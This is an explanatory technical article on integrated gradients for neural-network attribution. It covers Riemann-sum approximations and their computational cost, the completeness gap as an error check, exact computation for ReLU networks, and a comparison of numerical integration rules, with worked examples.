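# Faster integrated gradients: how path-based attributions are approximated, and what the approximations get wrong

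## What are integrated gradients, and why are they costly to compute?

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives every input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number, called an attribution, for that feature's share in the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, a question classifier, a translation system and networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a protein. Some of the results were directly useful to developers. In the question classifier, the name "charles" pushed the output towards "this is a yes/no question". In one of the chemistry networks, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a gap in the architecture.

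A trained network can be treated as a function F that takes n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one number, such as the probability that the image shows a fireboat. A forward pass computes F once, from the input through all the layers to the output. The gradient of F at an input is the list of its n partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers to the input. One backward pass yields all n derivatives, however large n is, but it requires a forward pass first because the derivatives depend on the values computed inside the network.

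In a linear model, a feature contributes exactly its coefficient times its value. Gradient × Input extends this idea to deep networks by multiplying the gradient at the input by the feature's change from a reference input, called the baseline. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The baseline represents missing information, such as a black image for an image classifier.

### Saturation

Gradient × Input fails on functions that level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network small enough to check by hand, with one input and one ReLU (a unit that returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise):

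$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) increases from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2. Because x is the only feature, it must account for the whole increase. But F has slope 1 only until x = 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and Gradient × Input gives x an attribution of 0.

This condition, in which a feature matters but the gradient at the input is near zero because the output has levelled off, is called saturation. It also occurs in real networks. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, fades in a photograph of a fireboat from black and plots the probability that an image classifier (Inception V1) assigns to "fireboat". The probability rises mostly at the start, is largely flat between 60% and 100% of full brightness, and ends at about 40%. The average pixel gradient drops steeply along the way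 and briefly falls below zero. A gradient taken at the full-brightness photograph therefore comes from the flat part of the curve and gives little information about which pixels raised the probability.

### The integral

IG's remedy is to collect gradients over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and i for the feature in question. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

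As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. At α = 0.5, every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. The fraction under the integral is the partial derivative for feature i at that point. The integral averages this derivative over the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change in feature i from baseline to input. So IG is Gradient × Input with the gradient at the input replaced by the average gradient along the line.

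In the ReLU example, the line runs through the points 2α. The derivative is 1 when α is below one half and 0 when it is above, so the integral is 1/2. The feature changes by 2 along the line, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the full increase in the output.

The numbers match because IG satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since summing the formula over all features turns the integrand into the rate at which F changes along the line. Completeness puts attributions in the same units as the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore report that, for one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms made up 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages would have no meaning for a method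 that only ranks features.

Several other properties helped to make the method popular:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (Gradient × Input breaks this rule in the example above; completeness implies it.)
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring.
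- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles in the function, and have the same values in the input and the same values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

The 2017 paper also claimed that IG is the only method of its kind with these properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later authors disproved the original claim by finding other paths that follow the straight line whenever symmetry requires it and leave it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove corrected versions. One adds the requirement that attributions not depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same share in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.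 Together with symmetry, this singles out the straight line among paths on which no feature reverses direction. The corrections leave the formula for IG unchanged. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also note that the formula is sometimes undefined. If a model outputs the larger of two features and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the partial derivatives do not exist at any point on the line, so the attribution does not exist either. Networks built from ReLUs have such kinks too, but a line normally crosses them only at isolated points, which do not affect the integral.

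These properties don't fully settle what a fair share is. Suppose F returns the smaller of two features, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The first feature is always the smaller one along the straight line, so IG assigns it the full rise of 1 and assigns the second feature 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, averages each feature's contribution over all orders, and assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argued for IG because it takes less computation. With n features, the Shapley value averages over n factorial orders, and even one order takes n evaluations of the network, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

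### From the integral to a sum

For a real network nobody can write the integral down in closed form. What one can do is evaluate the gradient at m points on the line and average. The 2017 paper uses equally spaced points that end at the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is a Riemann sum, the textbook approximation of an area by thin rectangles. Each of the m points is a step, and each step costs one forward and one backward pass. With five steps the ReLU example looks like this:

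| Step k | Point on the line | Output F | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 2/5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 0.8. The true value is 1, and the sum falls 0.2 short because no step landed in the last stretch before the kink at x = 1. For any odd number of steps m, this rule gives 1 − 1/m on the example, which is about 0.95 with 21 steps and about 0.99 with 101. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so the sum equals Gradient × Input, which is 0 here.

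The shortfall of 0.2 is the completeness gap, the amount by which the computed attributions miss F(x) − F(x′). Anyone can measure it, since it takes just two extra forward passes, one at each end of the line. Sundararajan and colleagues built their practical advice on it. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral "within 5%", and told developers to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output and add steps if the two disagree. (In an example with one feature, the gap is the error. With thousands of features, errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum, so a small gap is weaker evidence.)

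Their translation system needed more steps, between 100 and 1,000, which they attributed to the network's nonlinearity. Later work has mostly used between 20 and 1,000.

Software defaults are near the bottom of that range. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, uses 50 steps by default, according to its reference page, Captum's *Integrated Gradients*. Its default integration rule is also better than the sum above. Google Cloud advises users of its explanation service to start at 50 steps and increase the number until the completeness check is within the error they want, up to the service's limit of 100. For image classifiers, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses 200 steps and a black baseline, and describes this as standard practice. The TensorFlow tutorial repeats the range of 20 to 300 and adds that an accurate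 approximation can take thousands of steps.

Some applications need far fewer steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, reports a case in which 4 steps recovered 99.42% of the change in predicted temperature. The completeness gap at 4 steps still varied considerably across other targets, and the paper recommends 8 steps on a local machine with a graphics processor (GPU). Step counts range from 4 to 1,000 because the number needed depends on how the gradient changes along the line. A few points are enough if it hardly changes, but if it changes sharply, as it apparently does in the translation network, the points have to be close enough together to capture those changes. No single number of steps is therefore right for all models, or even for all inputs to one model.

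### The path for text

An image can fade in from black because pixel values can change gradually, but there are no intermediate values between words. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a long vector of numbers, in a table. The path for IG runs through these embeddings. The usual baseline replaces each embedding with a vector of zeros, so the halfway point of the path halves every number in each embedding. For the translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline with all embeddings set to zero except those of the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

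They point out that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to the model, since no text produces it. They defend it as a baseline on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word. The points between the baseline and the input are not natural inputs either. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) note in *XU-RS* that the average of two token vectors need not correspond to any actual word. They use other real exam questions as baselines, cutting or padding them to the length of the question under study so that each position has a counterpart to interpolate with.

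The gradient then has one entry for every coordinate of every embedding, so the user has to combine each token's coordinate attributions into one score. Adding them up preserves completeness. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the length of the vector of coordinate attributions. These lengths are never negative and don't sum to the change in output, so they keep the signed sum separately as a numerical check. Neither method needs additional passes, because one backward pass computes the gradient for all the coordinates.

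### Counting the cost

The number of gradients in a job is a product of four numbers:

gradients = inputs × outputs explained × baselines × steps

IG needs more computation than Gradient × Input because it calculates a gradient at each step. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists the number of forward and backward passes as the number of steps times the number of examples for IG, and as just the number of examples for single-gradient methods. For language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) puts IG's extra computation at about 20 times that of a single-gradient method, even with a low step count.

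The number of outputs enters because a gradient belongs to one output number. A classifier usually needs an explanation for its top class only. A translation is different, since every output token has a probability of its own. The German sentence in the 2017 paper, "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", has five words. If each is one token, then 100 to 1,000 steps apiece make 500 to 5,000 gradients for a greeting. (Strictly, the outputs can share the forward pass at each point if the model receives the same text, but each of them needs its own backward pass.)

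If a single baseline seems too arbitrary, a researcher can average over many, but this multiplies the number of gradients. Taking 50 steps from each of 1,024 baselines would require 51,200 gradients for a single input. For each gradient, Expected Gradients, the variant that Achara and colleagues use, draws a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, so the number of gradients equals the number of samples rather than baselines × steps. Even so, averaging three runs of 1,024 samples on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B took them 3,072 gradients per question, or 307,200 for the 100 questions in their main study.

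The number of features is not a factor in the product, which keeps IG's computation low compared with some other attribution methods. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which deals with loss forecasts at banks, gives the computation as roughly the number of steps times the computation for one gradient, and notes that it does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does for exact Shapley values. Feature ablation, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how the output changes, takes one forward pass per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would therefore need 150,528 forward passes, one for each value, against 200 or 300 forward and backward passes for IG. For this reason, people who ablate images reset whole patches. IG still takes much more computation than a single gradient, and this becomes a problem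 when the other factors in the product grow.

### Waiting time and memory

Some ways of speeding up IG reduce waiting time but not total computation. On a straight-line path, every interpolated input is known in advance, so the software can send them through the network together in a batch. A single input often leaves part of a GPU idle, so processing 50 points in a batch can take much less time than processing them one after another, even though the number of multiplications is the same.

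Processing the points in a batch takes a lot of memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass for every point until it runs the backward pass. Captum's comparison matrix lists memory for IG as growing with steps × examples × features, against examples × features for Gradient × Input. By default, the library sends all points through at once, which can use up the available memory. In *Gradient memory Issue*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, someone with 16 GB of GPU memory asks why IG keeps running out of it, and a reply says that a batch of 50 points is probably too large for the card. Captum has an option that splits the points into chunks and processes them one after another. Memory use then depends on the size of the chunk, and the number of steps is limited by how long the user is willing to wait.

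Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, timed IG on different numbers of GPUs. They ran it with 2,990 steps on one image of 224 by 224 pixels, using the image classifier VGG19. One GPU took 41.62 seconds, four took 26.41 and eight took 15.06. Using eight GPUs instead of one made the run about 2.8 times faster, but raised the total GPU time from about 42 seconds to about 120. On the single GPU, each step took about 14 milliseconds. At that rate, an explanation with 300 steps takes around 4 seconds, which is manageable for one image, but 10,000 such explanations take between 11 and 12 hours. Faster chips shorten these times and larger models lengthen them, but neither changes how many times more computation IG needs than a single gradient.

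Batching also requires a path that is fixed in advance. Guided IG, a variant designed to produce less noisy attributions, uses the gradient at each point to choose the next one, moving the features whose gradients are low, so it must finish each step before starting the next. Myana and colleagues found that this made its time per step substantially higher than that of ordinary IG, even though both methods scale linearly with the number of steps.

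## How wrong is an approximate attribution, and how can one tell?

The attribution error is the difference, feature by feature, between an approximate attribution and the exact one. Computing it requires the exact values, which nobody has for most networks, so people usually judge an approximation by something easier to measure, above all the completeness gap. A function of two features is enough to show the trouble with this:

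$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^3 - x_2^3 + x_1 + x_2$$

Take (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input. The partial derivatives are 3x₁² + 1 and 1 − 3x₂². Along the line both features equal α, and the average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the exact attributions are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. A single gradient gives different numbers:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact IG | 2 | 0 | 2 |
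| One gradient at the input | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| One gradient at the midpoint | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 2, which is the full change in the output. The completeness gap is therefore zero for both approximations, yet the gradient at the input doubles the share of x₁ and charges x₂ with a drop of 2. (Resetting x₂ to 0 and leaving x₁ at 1 does not change the output at all.)

### Why a small completeness gap proves little

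The sum of the attributions depends only on the slope of the output along the line. In the example this slope is (3α² + 1) + (1 − 3α²) = 2 at every point, so any single point on the line gives the right sum. But the gradient for one feature rises from 1 to 4 along the line, while the gradient for the other falls from 1 to −2. These changes cancel in the sum, so they don't show up in the completeness gap.

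Write eᵢ for the error in feature i. By completeness, the gap is the absolute value of the summed errors, and

$$\Big|\sum_i e_i\Big| \le \sum_i |e_i|$$

The gap is thus a lower bound on the summed absolute error, but it gives no upper bound. If the cubic terms in the example are c·x₁³ and −c·x₂³, the gradient at the input is off by 2c for each feature, but the two errors have opposite signs and cancel, so the gap is zero however large c is.

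Errors can cancel more when there are many features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the errors in these values were independent, similar in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum would typically be about 388 times smaller than the sum of their absolute sizes. Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, so the true factor could be quite different.

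Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, acknowledge that the gap is only a lower bound on the error, but use it because very inaccurate attributions will have a large gap on average. That is reasonable for comparing methods over thousands of images, but much less so for approving the explanation of one image. The bound also applies only to absolute sizes, and the gap can exceed the error when both are expressed as percentages. For example, if the exact attributions are 13 and −11 and the computed ones are 14 and −11, the gap and the summed error are both 1, which is 50% of the change in output but only about 4% of the summed absolute attributions.

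Captum returns the completeness gap under the name "approximation error", but the gap measures only the error in the total over all features, not the error in each feature. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states that the completeness error of a Riemann sum exactly equals its numerical integration error, which is true only of the total. The paper's method doesn't depend on this claim. It uses graph networks whose output is a polynomial of known degree, so a classical theorem guarantees the exact integral for every feature from a fixed number of points (8 in the experiments). On an ordinary network, a gap near zero doesn't guarantee that each feature's integral is accurate. In *IG-Lens* (2026), a variant for the layers of a transformer, the sum is exact by construction at any step count,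 so the gap can't be used to measure integration error.

The check can also use the wrong change in output. Achara and colleagues, who explain a model's uncertainty score, cut or pad each baseline question and run it with the position information and padding mask of the question being explained. The model's score for this altered baseline can differ from its score for the original baseline question. The attributions may then accurately account for a different change in score from the intended one, so Achara and colleagues separately check how much the baseline's score shifts.

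### Measures that compare two sets of attributions

When an exact or near-exact attribution is available, there are several ways to compare an approximation with it.

Relative error per feature divides the absolute error by the size of the exact attribution. It is undefined for x₂ in the example, where the exact attribution is 0, and it can be very large for features with exact attributions close to 0, even when the absolute error is negligible. Overall relative error avoids these problems by dividing the summed absolute error by the summed size of the exact attributions. Features with large attributions dominate this measure, so a feature with a small attribution can have the wrong sign without changing it much.

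Rank correlation compares the order of the features and ignores the attribution values. Spearman's version is 1 if the two orders agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It can mislead even a reader who only wants to know which features matter most, because most features in a large input hardly matter and their order can dominate the result. The weather model in *GNN-VIEW* has about 4.8 million input entries, and a forecast for one location depends mainly on entries nearby. *GNN-VIEW* uses Pearson's correlation between attribution maps instead of Spearman's, because the many near-zero entries would raise Spearman's "in a meaningless way". Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves, but it is still 1 if every attribution is too large by the same factor.

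Top-k overlap is the share of the k features with the largest attributions in one list that are also among the top k in the other. It is easy to understand and matches how people read explanations. It doesn't measure differences in the attribution values, in the order within the top k or in anything ranked lower, and it depends on k.

The example passes nearly all of these tests:

| Measure | Gradient at the input | Gradient at the midpoint |
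| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative error, x₁ | 100% | 12.5% |
| Relative error, x₂ | undefined | undefined |
| Overall relative error | 200% | 25% |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Completeness gap | 0 | 0 |

Only the measures that compare each feature's attribution with its exact value reveal the errors. Achara and colleagues report the same problem in controlled examples, where stable rankings hid inaccurate attribution values. Such errors matter little when the attributions are used only to highlight the five most important words, but they do matter when someone reports that a feature supplied 46% of a score.

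### Insertion and deletion tests

Insertion and deletion tests need no exact attribution, because they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. A deletion test removes features in order of attribution, highest first, usually by setting them to a baseline value, and runs the model after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise early and a larger area is better.

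Both tests use only the order of the features. All three attributions in the example rank x₁ first, so they get identical scores, including the one with an error of 200%. Swain and Singhi note that the insertion score does not measure how close a Riemann sum is to the integral. They report it because they assume that exact attributions would generally score higher than noisy ones. This is plausible, but it depends on the model as well as the arithmetic, because the exact integral may not give the ranking that the model responds to most strongly.

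*GNN-VIEW* reports a careful deletion test, which set weather inputs to their average over the training data and measured how far the forecast moved. The test compared removing inputs in the order IG ranked them with two controls, removing them in random order and removing the largest values first. It never removed the target variable's latest value at the target location, because the network copies that value straight to the output, so any method that ranked it first would have looked good. IG did well against both controls, and so did Gradient × Input. The test therefore supports both methods as guides to what moves the forecast, but it doesn't measure how much their attributions differ.

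Removing features also creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Achara and colleagues warn that a change in output may then reflect the unusual input rather than the importance of the removed features. Feng and colleagues try to reduce this effect in graphs by replacing a removed node's features with features from elsewhere in the same graph and averaging over ten random shuffles. They still advise using the resulting scores only to compare methods under the same procedure.

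### Computing the exact answer for a ReLU network

The attribution error can be measured directly in networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window). *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm, ExactLine, that computes IG for these networks without approximating the integral.

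The algorithm follows the line from the baseline to the input through the network, one layer at a time:

1. A layer that only multiplies by weights and adds constants maps a straight line to a straight line, so nothing happens there.
2. At a ReLU layer, the number that enters each unit changes at a constant rate along the line. It can therefore cross zero at most once. If it is q at the start and r at the end, the crossing is at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way, and the algorithm cuts the line at that point.
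3. Each piece leaves the layer as a straight segment. The algorithm sends every piece through the next layer and cuts it again where necessary.
4. After the last layer, no ReLU switches on or off within a piece. The network is affine there (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant), so its gradient is the same at every point of the piece.
5. One gradient per piece is then enough. Multiplying it by the change in each feature over the piece, and adding up the pieces, gives the exact integral.

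Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the cutting with a tiny network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. The approval score is ReLU(−1.7 × age + income + 3). They follow someone from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50. The number entering the ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. (The premium has its own crossing two thirds of the way, which makes three pieces in all.)

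The exact attributions for the approval score follow from the gradient, which is (0, 0) on the first third of the line and (−1.7, 1) on the rest. Age changes by 10, so its attribution is 10 × 2/3 × (−1.7) = −11.33. Income changes by 20, so its attribution is 20 × 2/3 × 1 = 13.33. They add up to 2, the rise in the score. A Riemann sum with five steps that ends at the input has four of its five points where the gradient is nonzero, and gives −13.6 and 16. The errors are about −2.3 and 2.7, which mostly cancel, so the attributions add up to 2.4, only 0.4 more than the rise in the score. Here the approximation would still fail the usual 5% rule, because 0.4 is 20% of that rise.

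Sotoudeh and Thakur then studied three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For every test image, they computed both exact and approximate attributions against a black baseline. They set the number of steps for the approximation using the completeness check that Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended. In another experiment, they raised the number of steps until the approximation was within 5% of the exact attribution.

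| Network | Mean error when the completeness check sets the steps | Gradients for exact IG (average) | Steps to get within 5% of exact IG (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convsmall | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 |
| convmedium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 |
| convbig | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 |

The step counts in the last column are for a sum that starts at the baseline, the usual choice at the time; another integration rule needed fewer. They all lie within the familiar range of 20 to 300 steps, so that range was about right for these networks. The problem was the stopping rule, which was met while the attributions were still off by a quarter to almost a half. The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they are somewhat low.

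An approximation can get within 5% of the exact attribution with a small fraction of the gradients that the exact computation needs. The number of linear pieces along the path could in theory grow as the number of units per layer raised to the power of the number of layers. In practice, most ReLUs never switch along a given line, and the exact method, ExactLine, took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. On networks for ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, it took more than an hour because of the max-pooling layers, and storing the internal values often needed hundreds of gigabytes.

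### Later measurements, and transformers

The error table is from 2019 and covers small networks. Nobody can simply repeat the experiment on a current language model because, as Swain and Singhi point out, ExactLine doesn't apply to layer normalisation or attention, which are standard parts of a transformer. Neither is piecewise linear, so there are no pieces with a constant gradient. Later work has mostly reported completeness gaps.

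Swain and Singhi measured the gap for the image classifier InceptionV3 on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. With the usual equally spaced steps, the gap averaged 70.8% of the change in output at 16 steps, 37.4% at 32, 16.6% at 64 and 6.6% at 128, so even 128 steps would fail the 5% rule on average.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested between 100 and 1,500 steps on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. It varied more and fell more slowly for Qwen2.5, so the researchers used 1,000 steps for that model. They used IG to pick the five most important words in each question, which they then fed back to the model. The completeness gap does not directly measure whether those were the right words. Fewer steps might have found the same five,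 and even 500 might have missed one.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports the gap for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For photographs of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% at 128 steps, 0.9% at 256 and 0.2% at 512. At 512 steps it was 0.05% for mailbags but still 1.1% for convertibles. Each figure is the gap in the average over a class's images, so errors can cancel between images as well as between features, and the gap for a single photograph may be larger. None of the three works measures the error per feature on a transformer, so they don't show whether errors like those on the CIFAR-10 networks occur there.

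Liu and colleagues extended IG from single features to chains of neurons. In a small network for handwritten digits, they scored the 16,384 chains that run from one hidden neuron to the output for the digit 3. They used 512 steps as the reference, and at 64 steps the overlap of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 chains exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images. At 8 steps, the completeness gap of the whole network was below 1%, but all 16,384 scores were exactly zero for 179 of the 1,012 images, probably because the hidden neuron was active only on a short stretch of the line and none of the 8 points fell there. Liu and colleagues left those images out of the overlap figures for 8 steps.

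### Checks that work on any network

Without exact values, the most direct check is to double the number of steps and see how much each attribution changes. For the cubic example, with equally spaced steps that end at the input, the results are:

| Steps | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Change in x₁ from the row above | Remaining error in x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | | 2 |
| 2 | 2.875 | −0.875 | 2 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
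| 4 | 2.406 | −0.406 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.406 |
| 8 | 2.195 | −0.195 | 2 | 0.211 | 0.195 |
| 16 | 2.096 | −0.096 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

The change from one row to the next is a good estimate of the remaining error, while the sum does not indicate this error at any step count. When the gradient varies smoothly, the error of this rule shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m. Going from m to 2m steps therefore removes about half of the error, so the change is about as large as the error that remains. The check needs 2m gradients in total if the software keeps the first m, since the new points include all the old ones.

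*GNN-VIEW* sets its defaults by doubling the number of steps. The developers correlated the attributions at m and 2m steps for 50 random forecasts and 50 of the worst ones, and found them fairly stable from 4 steps on. At 4 steps, the attributions for the worst forecasts recovered a median of 96% of the change in output, though the gap for some forecasts was above 5%. Correlation ignores a common scale factor, so it makes sense to look at the absolute changes in the attributions too.

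Doubling the number of steps can fail as a check in two ways. First, a result can be accurate by luck. Sotoudeh and Thakur found cases where 5 steps gave a very accurate result but 4 or 6 gave a very poor one, so they counted an approximation as good only if it stayed within 5% when they added up to 5 more steps. Second, both results can be wrong in the same way. In the digit network, 38 images still had only zeros at 16 steps. If the 16 points included the 8 earlier ones, as equally spaced points that end at the input do, the results for 8 and 16 steps would have agreed perfectly on those images, and both would have been wrong.

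One can check an attribution with little extra computation by comparing two integration rules at the same number of steps. A sum that starts at the baseline and one that ends at the input share all but one of their points, so computing both takes only one extra gradient. In the cubic example with 4 steps, they give 1.656 and 2.406 for x₁, whose exact value is 2. The exact value is guaranteed to lie between the two sums only if the feature's gradient keeps rising or keeps falling along the whole line, which is hard to know in advance. Adding points halfway between the old ones takes more computation but is more likely to sample a short stretch that the old ones missed. In Captum, switching rules means changing one argument.

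The most informative check is to compare the approximation with a many-step reference on a sample of inputs. *GNN-VIEW* does this for its hurricane example with 64 steps, which recover 99.99% of the change in the forecast. Compared with this reference, 4 steps swapped two variables in the temperature ranking and made a few rainfall attributions slightly too small. For ReLU networks of moderate size, Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend running ExactLine on a test set and using the results to choose the number of steps. For other networks, the reference is itself an approximation, so it needs its own doubling check. For example, 512 steps would be a weaker reference for the photographs of convertibles than for the mailbags.

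Computing the reference attributions for only a sample of inputs adds little computation. Running 1,024 steps on 20 inputs takes 20,480 gradients, about 4% of what a job with 10,000 inputs and 50 steps takes. One can then compare the approximation with the reference using whichever measure fits the purpose, such as the overlap of the top five words or the relative error of a reported share. The worst errors in the sample matter as much as the average, although a sample of 20 will often miss a problem that affects one input in a hundred.

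## Which numerical integration rule needs the fewest gradients?

An integration rule consists of points on the line from the baseline to the input and a weight for each point. All the usual rules have the same form:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \sum_{k} w_k \, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The points αₖ lie between 0 and 1, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Almost all of the computation goes into the gradients, so a rule with better points and weights improves the accuracy for free. (This only holds for weights that approximate the plain average. Weight functions like those in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) change the integral itself.)

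If m equal intervals divide the line, the common rules are:

- The left sum uses the gradient at the start of each interval, with equal weights.
- The right sum uses the gradient at the end of each interval. This is the formula in the 2017 paper.
- The midpoint rule uses the gradient in the middle of each interval.
- The trapezoidal rule is the average of the left and right sums. It needs m + 1 gradients, and the two at the ends of the line get half weight.
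- Simpson's rule uses the same m + 1 points, with m even and weights in the pattern 1, 4, 2, 4, …, 4, 1. This amounts to fitting a parabola through three points at a time.
- Gauss-Legendre quadrature gives up equal spacing. Its m points and weights come from a table, and the points are denser near the ends. With m = 4 they lie at 0.069, 0.330, 0.670 and 0.931, and the inner two have weights of 0.326 each against 0.174 for the outer two.
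- Random sampling draws m points uniformly and weights them equally.

### Smooth gradients

Swain and Singhi derive the left sum's error from the slope of the gradient. If g(α) is a feature's gradient along the line and g′ is its rate of change, the gradient changes by about g′h over an interval of width h. The left sum omits this change, so it misses a triangle of area about ½|g′|h². With m intervals of width 1/m, the triangles add up to at most the average of |g′| divided by 2m. The trapezoidal rule includes the triangles, so its only remaining error comes from curvature, and that error shrinks like 1/m².

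The cubic example from the previous section, in which the exact attribution of x₁ is 2, shows the difference with four intervals:

| Rule | Gradients | Error for smooth gradients | x₁ with m = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left sum | m | 1/m | 1.656 |
| Right sum | m | 1/m | 2.406 |
| Midpoint | m | 1/m² | 1.984 |
| Trapezoidal | m + 1 | 1/m² | 2.031 |
| Simpson | m + 1 | 1/m⁴ | 2 |
| Gauss-Legendre | m | faster than any power of 1/m | 2 |
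| Random sampling | m | 1/√m | typically off by 0.45 |

Gauss-Legendre would have needed only two points here, because m points integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly and the gradient in this example is quadratic. *Faster Training of Neural ODEs Using Gauß-Legendre Quadrature* (2023) picks the rule for its integrals because it has the best error rate. But *A General Approach for Lookback Option Pricing under Markov Models* (2021), which compares the same rules for a problem in finance, warns that Gauss-Legendre fails if the function is not smooth enough. Both papers give the same error bound, which on a line of length 1 is

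$$|\text{error}| \le \frac{(m!)^4}{(2m+1)\,\big((2m)!\big)^3}\; \max \big|g^{(2m)}\big|$$

The fraction shrinks extremely fast as m grows, but the other factor, the largest value of the 2m-th derivative of g, can grow just as fast when g changes sharply.

### A narrow rise

Suppose a network has a single feature that goes from 0 to 1, and its output along the path is

$$F(a) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(20(a - 0.2)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

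The output climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between a = 0.09 and a = 0.31 and is nearly flat afterwards, much like the fireboat classifier's. This function is perfectly smooth. The exact attribution is F(1) − F(0) = 0.982, and the rules give:

| Rule | m = 4 | m = 8 | m = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left sum | 1.084 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Right sum | 0.995 | 0.942 | 0.969 |
| Midpoint | 0.889 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
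| Trapezoidal (one extra gradient) | 1.040 | 0.964 | 0.980 |
| Simpson (one extra gradient) | 1.349 | 0.939 | 0.985 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 0.642 | 1.007 | 0.982 |

With four gradients, the crudest rule, the right sum, looks best, and the two most sophisticated rules are off by more than a third. The right sum is this accurate only by coincidence. Its only point on the rise is a = 0.25, where the slope is 3.93, and a quarter of that is 0.983, almost exactly the whole change. With five steps, the right sum gives 1.072. If the centre of the rise moves from 0.2 to 0.15, four steps give 0.530, although the exact value is 0.953.

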